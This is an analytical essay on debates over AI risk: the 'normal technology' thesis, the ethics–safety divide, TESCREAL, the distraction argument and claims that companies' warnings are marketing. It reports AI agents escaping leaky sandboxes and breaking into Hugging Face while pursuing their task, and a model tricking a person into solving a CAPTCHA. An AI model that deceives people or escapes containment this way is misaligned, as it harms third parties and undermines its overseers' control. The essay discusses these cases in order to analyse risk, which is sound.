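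People often mistake the "AI as normal technology" argument for a claim that AI will disappoint. Interest in the essay surged after many readers found OpenAI's GPT-5 underwhelming, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told these new supporters that they might not have understood it. In an interview, Narayanan described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, and a critic asks in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* what is normal about that. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan said in a July 2026 conference speech, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that makes AI better.

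Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome but do not assign probabilities to others. This limits how useful their forecast is for decisions about release, which may depend on the risk of an unlikely but very harmful accident.

### What each claim means for a release

If a model lacks a dangerous ability, precautions against that ability are pointless. For example, a model that cannot find software flaws won't help a hacker find them, so that risk is no reason to withhold it from the public. Developers can also test directly whether a model lacks each ability.

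The argument that AI will spread slowly is reassuring about harms that come from widespread use, such as mass unemployment, because governments would have years to respond. It is much less reassuring about misuse, since a criminal needs only one copy of a model or one account. Slow adoption can even make a release more dangerous by adding to the defenders' disadvantage. A hospital with old computers and a long purchasing process, for example, may take years to start using AI for defence.

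The argument that society will adapt favours spending on defences over withholding models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience and to reduce uncertainty about AI. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But a short delay in releasing a model can give society time to adapt, and testing the model is one way to reduce uncertainty. The argument also depends on people being able to recover from whatever goes wrong.

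### What the results of 2026 refute

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

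These results refute the broad claim that AI cannot reason or plan. Nobody could have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by repeating what was already in books, and breaking into a company's systems requires several steps towards a goal. Ng's description of AI as very limited and LeCun's 2024 claim that it lacks a cat's ability to reason and plan no longer fit the evidence.

Neither result refutes LeCun's narrower claim. He made exceptions for mathematics and software in Seoul, and neither result shows that a language model understands physical objects as well as a toddler does. Both fields also suit AI unusually well because a computer can often check the answer at once, whereas a new drug needs months or years of trials. Claude also had a human co-author. But the exception for software matters a great deal for decisions about release, because a model that is excellent at code can still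 attack a bank's computers even if it can't handle everyday physical tasks.

The two results hardly affect the argument that "it will spread slowly", which is about how people use AI after it is built. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, looked at how people were using generative AI in November 2026 and found the process so ordinary that he called it boring. Software may be an exception here too, since Narayanan told his July audience that programmers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this does not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

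Some evidence supports the claim that "society will adapt". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that the intruding agents reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox also show successful adaptation, but only by defenders who had a head start.

### High capability does not settle the question of control

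A system's capability does not determine how hard it is to control. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis required extraordinary ability but raised no problem of control, because Claude was working on the task it had been given and the checking software accepts or rejects each step regardless of who wrote it. Nobody has a similar checker for an instruction such as "win this contract without breaking any laws".

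The Hugging Face break-in is harder to interpret. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, the break-in is evidence of careless engineering and gives no reason to think AI is uncontrollable.

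People who fear loss of control can accept most of this description. Their argument requires only that a system pursue its task by means its owners did not intend, not that it hate anyone or want power. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports LeCun's older reply that fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines". That is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a machine that wants to dominate, but it does not address an agent that breaks into another company while doing its job.

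The incident shows that a leading developer failed to contain the agents it had, but not whether better sandboxes would hold more capable ones. Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher agreed with LeCun that AI companies understand too little about security, and gave this as a main reason why AI may do "great harm to the world". Krueger thinks many people would choose to use a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful even if it had a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone.

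### Sceptics who want precautions

Some people with a low opinion of current AI want stricter rules for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, told the US Senate in May 2023 that new systems should pass a safety review before wide release, much as medicines do. A product's unreliability can make it dangerous, especially if buyers believe the advertising.

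In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who experiments with AI's failures, calls the evidence for AGI flimsy and compares AGI conferences to a service in someone else's church. Still, he describes the people there as well-meaning experts and supports setting policy in advance to prevent needless catastrophes. He mainly fears that talk of superintelligence will persuade people to trust brittle systems with important decisions. He would like AI policymakers to learn from the Chevrolet Corvair, whose design advanced faster than its safety and whose failings changed how manufacturers built cars.

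The "normal technology" thesis is also compatible with such rules. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that the thesis's argument against drastic intervention does not apply to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

LeCun's opinion of language models is about as low as Marcus's, but he opposes holding them back. Alcolea (2026) quotes him in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* as saying that anyone who blocks an AI because they think it is dangerous is living in medieval obscurantism. According to Park, he said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building a jet if proper safety standards are in place. Aviation authorities test and certify each new type of jet before it carries passengers, and can ground it if they find a fault.

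## Why do researchers of AI's present harms distrust the safety field?

Researchers in AI ethics often share LeCun's low opinion of talk about superintelligence, but they want far stricter rules for AI than he does. Many of them distrust AI safety because they think it draws attention and money to speculative disasters while AI hurts real people now, and that a narrow group decides what counts as a risk. They also think that talk of all-powerful machines flatters the companies building them, and they object to the values the field has taken from effective altruism and from longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority. Experiments have found little sign that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, and the complaint about who decides what counts as a risk is better supported.

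### The pause letter and its critics

The two fields clashed most publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. As evidence that AI could pose profound risks, it cited several works, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues. That paper criticises large language models as systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Gebru had left Google in a dispute over it.

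Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they replied that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible proposals. They listed harms that companies were already causing: exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that enrich a few, filling the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power. They wanted the people who bear these harms to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output. They did not think technology executives, or academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money, should make the decisions.

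They object to AI hype partly because it obscures who is responsible for harm. People who think of a chatbot as a mind trust its answers too readily, and when it does harm they blame the machine instead of the company that built it. For example, a patient who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice and is told that "the AI went wrong" still does not know whom to sue.

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

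The critics overstated their case in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. In it, the institute had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and had proposed watermarks to identify synthetic media, which the critics also support. They were right that the letter ignored the workers and the data. On the same day as their reply, the institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), in which it called bias, misinformation and concentrated economic power "deeply concerning" and said that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It also confirmed that the pause would not affect the systems that worried the critics, which were already on the market.

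In 2023, critics who made the charge of hype could reasonably doubt that AI had what the institute called "human-competitive intelligence". That doubt is hard to maintain for mathematics and software after what AI systems did in those fields in 2026. But the critics' arguments about labour, data and power never depended on AI being weak, and a more capable system gives more power to whoever owns it.

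The editors of *Nature* took the critics' side later in 2023, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines as an example of dismissing existential risk. Its headline was "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This goes further than giving present harms most of the attention, since an editor could do that and still want somebody to check whether the larger danger is real.

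### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went on to ask why so many companies want to build AGI in the first place. Their answer is a group of seven movements for which, as DAIR's *TESCREAL* explains, they coined an acronym in 2023. (DAIR is the research institute that Gebru founded.) The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- Extropianism, an early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism
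- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon surpass ours and transform the world
- Cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligent life through space
- Rationalism, in this case the online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking
- effective altruism
- longtermism

In the paper that followed, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that all seven movements are closely tied to transhumanism, which eugenicists developed in the twentieth century, and that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in them, for instance as a preoccupation with IQ. They add that the movements predict either paradise or doom, and that sympathetic billionaires have given them tens of billions of dollars. On this account, the hope that AGI will solve every problem and the fear that it will kill everyone come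 from the same belief, and a company that holds it can call itself a safety organisation while selling unsafe products and avoiding blame for them.

Where a belief came from does not show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation and regression, which ethics researchers now use to measure bias in algorithms. Testing is likewise the way to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, no matter who first raised the concern. A belief's origins are more relevant to whom we trust with decisions. If the people who choose which risks count also rank human beings by intelligence, those they rank low have good reason to want someone else to choose.

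Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, doubts that the label is informative. The seven movements overlap, but a person can give to effective altruist charities and worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Many people who fear loss of control, including Hinton and Bengio, came to the subject from machine learning. An argument against longtermism does not apply to them if they are worried about people alive today.

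Torres, in *TESCREAL*, presents the framework as an account of the root causes of the AGI race, but Gebru's own earlier work, written with co-authors in 2023, attributed the race to the profit motive. Both ideology and profit may drive the race, but a company that cared only about profit would also build the most capable system it could sell, so the race by itself is weak evidence of ideology.

Gebru and Torres have a better argument that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Engineers can test a machine that reads X-rays because they know its purpose, so they can list the conditions it will meet and count its mistakes. Nobody can make such a list for a system that its makers sell as able to do anything, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Safety researchers know about this problem and respond by testing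 for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking. These tests can reveal dangers the researchers thought of, but cannot show that the system is otherwise safe. Anyone who accepts the argument has reason to support much stronger precautions than a six-month pause.

A newer version of the objection leaves eugenics out. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), whose 16 authors include Mitchell and Salvaggio, argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. One of the six traps it describes is an illusion of consensus, in which people appear to share a goal because they use the same word for different things. A release rule that took effect once a company reached AGI would have the same problem, since the company could dispute the definition.

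### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics who make what is known as the distraction argument say that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out their reasoning in steps. They hold that such talk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a dominant voice in policy, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

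Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings about AI attracted investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Executives signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and civil society groups with no product to sell. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. To support the claim about investment, a critic would need to show that the warnings brought in some of the money, and timing alone is not enough evidence.

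The argument also assumes that concern about one harm takes resources from work on another. This is sometimes true, since a legislature sits for a limited number of days and a doctoral student who joins a safety group is not available to study discrimination. It is less clear for money, because an effective altruist who funds research on loss of control might otherwise have bought malaria nets, in which case the grant takes nothing from research on biased algorithms.

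Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument about public opinion. In three online experiments in 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions. The five were all about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

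If the distraction argument were right about opinion, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than people who had read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop:

| Rating of immediate harms after headlines about extinction | Experiment | Change | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | +0.18 | 1 to 5 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | +0.12 | 1 to 5 |
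| Their impact if they happened | May | −0.42 | 1 to 10 |
| Their impact if they happened | June | +0.11 | 1 to 10 |

Only the February result remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and that result runs against the claim that warnings of existential risk distract people from immediate harms. The fall in May narrowly missed significance (a corrected p-value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), but it did not recur in June with a larger sample. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

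These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not distract people from bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly, whereas a minister who can introduce only one bill has to choose. The experiments did not measure effects on grants, laws or companies' safety budgets, where the critics think much of the damage occurs. A study of those effects would have to compare, for example, what funders paid for and what legislators proposed before and after the warnings of 2023.

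Some people have read more into the result. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as proof that the whole claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones.

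Campaigners who want the public to act on AI have reason to talk about present harms anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If so, messages about extinction draw little public attention away from present harms.

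The critics have a stronger case inside companies. Silva found that most leading developers' frameworks for holding back a model leave out discrimination, so a model can meet every condition for release while treating Black applicants worse than white ones. This does not prove that concern about safety displaced concern about discrimination, since the companies might have ignored discrimination anyway.

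### Two fields that rarely work together

Two studies of papers on AI safety and on AI's present harms found far more separation than open conflict between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined two people in the same camp. Since the camps are of similar size, random pairing would give about 50%. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking one camp to the other.

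The real gap is probably smaller than the headline figure. Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to camps by counting safety and ethics keywords in their papers, and a paper that two people write together counts towards both of their labels. If one of them has only two papers, the shared paper may determine half of that person's label, so the counting method itself makes co-authors look alike. Also, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

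The dependence on a few well-connected people is also less specific to the safety–ethics divide than it looks. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes, so most of the concentration comes from a handful of prolific authors and would appear however the network was divided. It is more telling that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But the share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

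Keywords are a crude way to sort papers. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword list on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. It caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but it also wrongly flagged 41% of papers that were not about safety and 56% of those that were not about ethics. They used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and it agreed with human checkers more than 90% of the time. But they still assigned papers to camps by keyword. "Testing" and "validation" were on the safety list, so a paper on racial bias that described its validation could count as partly about safety.

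Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat the other field's ideas. They gathered 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, including work that laboratories had posted online. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. The other 163 consisted of 72 that placed the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 attempts to bridge the fields, and 32 that confronted the other side.

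A "disengaged" paper may still mention the other field. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest mention it only in passing. Confrontation is more common in ethics papers (26) than in safety papers (six), but only 1.5% of ethics papers are confrontational. Some confrontational papers give reasons that a safety researcher could answer, such as that fears of losing control depend on abilities many deployed systems lack, so it would be wrong to count their disagreement as outright rejection.

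The counts for the small categories are the least certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check. If the model misfiled just 1% of the disengaged papers, about 34 papers would be in the wrong category, more than it found in open confrontation. The broad pattern would hold even with a much larger error, since disengaged papers outnumber confrontational ones by about 100 to one.

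Silence about the other field is therefore far more common in the research literature than open rejection, but it is hard to know what the silence means. A researcher who studies bias in mortgage lending has no need to discuss runaway AI. Another may stay silent because she thinks the other field is not worth citing. Reviewers and editors also tend to remove insults from papers. The dispute over the pause letter took place in public statements, on social media and in the press, which neither study covers.

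Safety researchers, in turn, object that an engineer told a model should serve "justice" may not know what to change in the code. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Either field can be careless in neglecting the other's work, and the results of the two studies are consistent with neglect in both directions.

### What both fields want before release

Gebru and her colleagues opposed the Future of Life Institute in 2023, but the two groups agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both wanted ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and both wanted developers to be held responsible for the harm their products do. They also agreed that technology executives should not decide for everyone else. The Future of Life Institute asked for independent experts to audit new systems. Gebru and her colleagues wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and the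 design of their models, which such auditors could then examine.

AI ethics researchers have long run outside audits to check hiring and facial recognition systems for bias. Gebru and Mitchell also helped develop standard documents that describe a dataset or a model and its limits. OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4 follows the same idea. The Future of Life Institute used it as evidence in 2023 because it described how the model could trick a person into solving an online test meant to keep machines out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among AI ethics and AI safety papers that engage with the other field, about three-quarters from each field discuss what evidence a claim of safety needs. These papers disputed a risk or safeguard outright in only 1.4% of the positions they took.

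Researchers in the two fields disagree about what an audit should look for. A program that wrongly refuses benefits to disabled people would pass a test for dangerous capabilities if it is too simple to help anyone build a weapon. A model that writes working malware may still pass a test for bias, because it treats every user equally. An auditor hired to look for only one of these problems could approve a system that has the other, so each group has reason to fear that the other will decide what auditors look for.

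The two groups also disagree about disclosure and timing. Publishing a model's design helps outsiders find its flaws, but safety researchers worry that it may also help someone copy a dangerous system. Many safety proposals apply to the next, more powerful model, while ethics researchers want to correct or withdraw products that people already use. If a laboratory delayed its next release by a year to finish safety tests, nothing would change for the workers who filter the current model's output or the artists whose pictures were used to train it.

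## Are AI companies' warnings a form of marketing?

Gebru and her colleagues complained in 2023 that talk of all-powerful machines adds to the hype around AI. By the autumn of 2026, other critics were saying more bluntly that AI companies frighten the public to sell their products. Calling a product dangerous does imply that it is powerful, which may please investors and customers. There is good evidence that some of the people giving the warnings believe them, but very little evidence on whether the warnings raise sales.

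### The charge

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) responds that a warning can be sincere, even correct, and still work as advertising. He argues that companies worth trillions of dollars need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end civilisation. Such a product, he suggests, could surely also handle routine work such as answering emails.

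Serazio describes an effect that he thinks occurs whether or not anyone intends it. It doesn't follow that the companies issue warnings in order to sell their products, let alone that the warnings are false.

How well a warning works as marketing also depends on the danger it describes. A warning about hacking advertises a useful ability, because a model that finds flaws in software is valuable to anyone with software to protect. A warning about loss of control is a worse advertisement, because the company is admitting that it cannot guarantee the product will follow instructions. A bank that wants help with its paperwork may well choose a less advanced product. Investors may react differently, since they are betting on who will own the technology in ten years.

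The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) writes in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that fear has "worked brilliantly" as a strategy. To show this, someone would have to compare sales or investment with and without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues found no such evidence for investment.

Other critics think the companies use their warnings as a distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas American cigarette companies in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by sowing doubt and calling for more research. Emily Bender calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty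 Associate says*, 2026). Technology leaders reply that they are only warning people about an inevitable future, according to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. Another charge is that the companies want rules that would keep out smaller rivals.

Ordinary readers who suspect that the warnings are marketing are easy to find. One commenter on *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, writes that oil companies hid the harm they did while AI companies advertise theirs, presumably both to raise their share prices. Such comments don't show how many people hold this opinion.

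### Criti-hype

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). In criti-hype, a company exaggerates what its product can do, and a critic believes the exaggeration and adds a frightening consequence. The public then hears the same inflated claim from both the company and its critic, and has more reason to believe it.

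*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, uses the example of software sold as able to recognise emotions. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Anyone who repeats this fear also implies that the software works, which may help its makers sell it for uses that no law yet covers. People are then harmed by the software's mistakes, while legislators try to prevent harms that it is not accurate enough to cause.

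The idea of criti-hype applies only if the claim about the technology is inflated. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarizes Vinsel's argument as saying that critics hype a technology to make its dangers look larger. If the technology works as described, the critic is right. Readers therefore cannot identify criti-hype from the tone of a warning and have to find out what the product does. Developers and outsiders can test whether a product can hack, but they cannot directly test whether it could cause extinction, so people who call that claim inflated are also making a forecast.

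Vinsel's term originally described people who criticise a technology, but writers now often apply it to the people who build one. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". He recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to rid the world of spam within two years and that Elon Musk once expected a man on Mars within ten years. These examples are a fair reason to discount technology executives' predictions. Jones also complains that journalists let Coxon talk about extinction without asking how it would happen or what the evidence was, and those are the right questions. But he goes too far in writing that none of the earlier fears, including loss of control, has come true. Three months earlier, OpenAI had failed to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

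Seymour does examine the argument. He objects that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so it is a mistake to treat its supposed goals as causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This is a serious objection to some accounts of how an AI would come to want power, but it is less reassuring about how an AI would behave. A thermostat wants nothing, yet it turns up the heating if someone opens a window and the room cools. A far more capable system could overcome obstacles in the same way, whether or not it wants anything.

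Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is harmful because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, whether or not it describes AI correctly. He therefore recommends "undermining hypers' legitimacy" over teaching people to spot false claims. This makes sense as advice to a political movement, since a company can gain too much power by telling the truth. But it is poor guidance on whether to release a particular model, because that decision depends on whether claims about the model are accurate. A campaign that discredits the people making those claims will also discredit any accurate warnings they give.

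### What a motive does to the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a selling motive should matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of new models are dangerous and that a company warns the public about 90% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the company warns about 90 of those. The value of a warning then depends on how often the company also warns about the 900 harmless models. If it does so at a rate *f*, then

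chance of danger after a warning = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*).

| Share of harmless models it warns about (*f*) | True warnings | False warnings | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

A company that would lose a lot by issuing false warnings belongs in the first row, where its warning raises a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 67%. A company with some desire for publicity belongs in the second row. If fear is such good publicity that a company warns about harmless models as often as dangerous ones, its warnings carry no information. A listener should then stay at 10% rather than conclude that the model is safe.

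A warning is evidence of safety only if the company warns more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones. This could happen if companies with serious problems kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, as cigarette makers did, while companies with dull products advertised them as dangerous. For example, if a company warned about 45% of its dangerous models and 90% of its harmless ones, a warning would lower a 10% chance of danger to about 5%. Anyone who treats warnings as reassuring needs evidence that companies behave this way, and even then a warning would not rule out danger.

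Honest people can end up in the bottom row too. Staff who are so worried that they would warn about any model, whatever its test results, tell listeners no more about a particular model than a cynical advertiser would. The same is true of executives who call every model safe.

### Were the worries there before the companies?

In October 2026, Alexander called every version of the marketing charge "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

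Alexander's evidence about outside experts comes from the AI Impacts survey, most of whose respondents were academics, and from Hinton and Bengio, who both began campaigning in 2023. He describes both men as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but he also says that Hinton left Google that year, which makes Hinton a former insider. The survey figures he quotes do not compare company staff with academics, so they cannot show that the two groups are equally worried. In Field's much smaller survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, which fits Alexander's argument but is weak evidence for it.

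Still, the outside experts are strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. A listener who ignores everything a company publishes still has to consider what Bengio says. An extra warning adds more if the speaker reached that view independently. In the middle row of the table, one warning raises the estimated chance of danger to 25%, and a second, independent warning of the same quality raises it to 50%. If the second speaker only repeats the first, the estimate stays at 25%. Many of the former employees on Alexander's list read the same essays and worked in the same offices as the people who stayed.

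General worry among outsiders also cannot confirm a claim about a specific model they have never used. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the large laboratories work with unreleased models, while most Americans judge AI by the products they have tried and wonder why it gets so much attention.

The historical record supports Alexander's second point. A 62-page transcript shows Dario Amodei debating the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president,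 Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Amodei's actions in these years are hard to explain as advertising for Anthropic, which he had not yet founded.

Sam Altman's record is more ambiguous. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product on the market, he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct. He may have changed his mind. A cynic would say he first warned people to attract idealistic recruits, then reassured them to attract customers. Even on that reading, he warned less as he had more to sell.

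An early belief can be sincere and still be wrong, and the sincerity of these companies' employees is less informative because of how the companies came about. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander recalls that until about 2023 the conventional wisdom in AI safety was that a global pause was unlikely. The movement therefore prepared for a race in which companies that took the danger seriously would hold the lead and use it to do safety research at the last moment. This gave people who feared AI more reason to join such a company than people who thought the fear absurd. The high level of worry among Anthropic's staff is therefore partly a result of who applied, which makes it weaker evidence of danger, much as a high proportion of vegetarians at an animal charity is weak evidence about the ethics of eating meat.

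Sincere fear can also serve a company's interests. Seymour does not doubt the sincerity of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In his view, the risk serves to justify the work, on the reasoning that if conscientious people do not build the technology, worse people will. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar complaint about Alexander's plan. He thinks the plan amounts to much the same thing as open jingoism: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

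Financial interests have since become a factor. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which built itself around the fear of AI, is now a public company losing some of the allies who helped create it. Critics quoted in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect the stock market listing to test the company's promise to put safety before commercial success. An executive who has worried since 2013 may now also own shares, and can choose which worries to publicise and when. Although the transcript is good evidence of his beliefs, it does little to explain the timing of a press release.

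### Would the plot be foolish?

Alexander's third point is the weakest as he summarises it, since companies sometimes do foolish things. There is some evidence that warnings harm the companies that issue them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

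DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that investors bought about $81 billion of shares despite the warning, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. Securities law requires a company to disclose what could go wrong, and since shareholders may sue over a risk it left out, lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. The warning is therefore weak evidence of danger, and it is also weak evidence of marketing because nobody knows what investors would have paid without it.

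If fear were such a good sales pitch, more technology companies would use it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which also builds AI models, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven in 2023 and said he had never worried about it. Both companies have made enormous sums while reassuring people. Those who see the warnings as marketing could answer that a young company needs attention more than Nvidia does. That is plausible for Anthropic in 2021, but less so for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

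The charge has a deeper weakness if its supporters will accept any behaviour as confirmation. Newport's commenter takes both the oil companies' silence and the AI companies' warnings as signs of greed. Axios notes that almost every version of the AI companies' message sounds suspicious, and that when they describe a very powerful future system, people ask why they are racing to build it. If a company would look greedy whether it warned or kept quiet, its warning cannot be evidence of greed, though the suspicion may still be right in each case.

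People who attack the warnings have interests as well. After Coxon resigned, some social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were promoting this story. He concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the message about AI risk and deserve scepticism. Anyone who discounts the warnings because of who pays for them should apply the same rule to the attacks.

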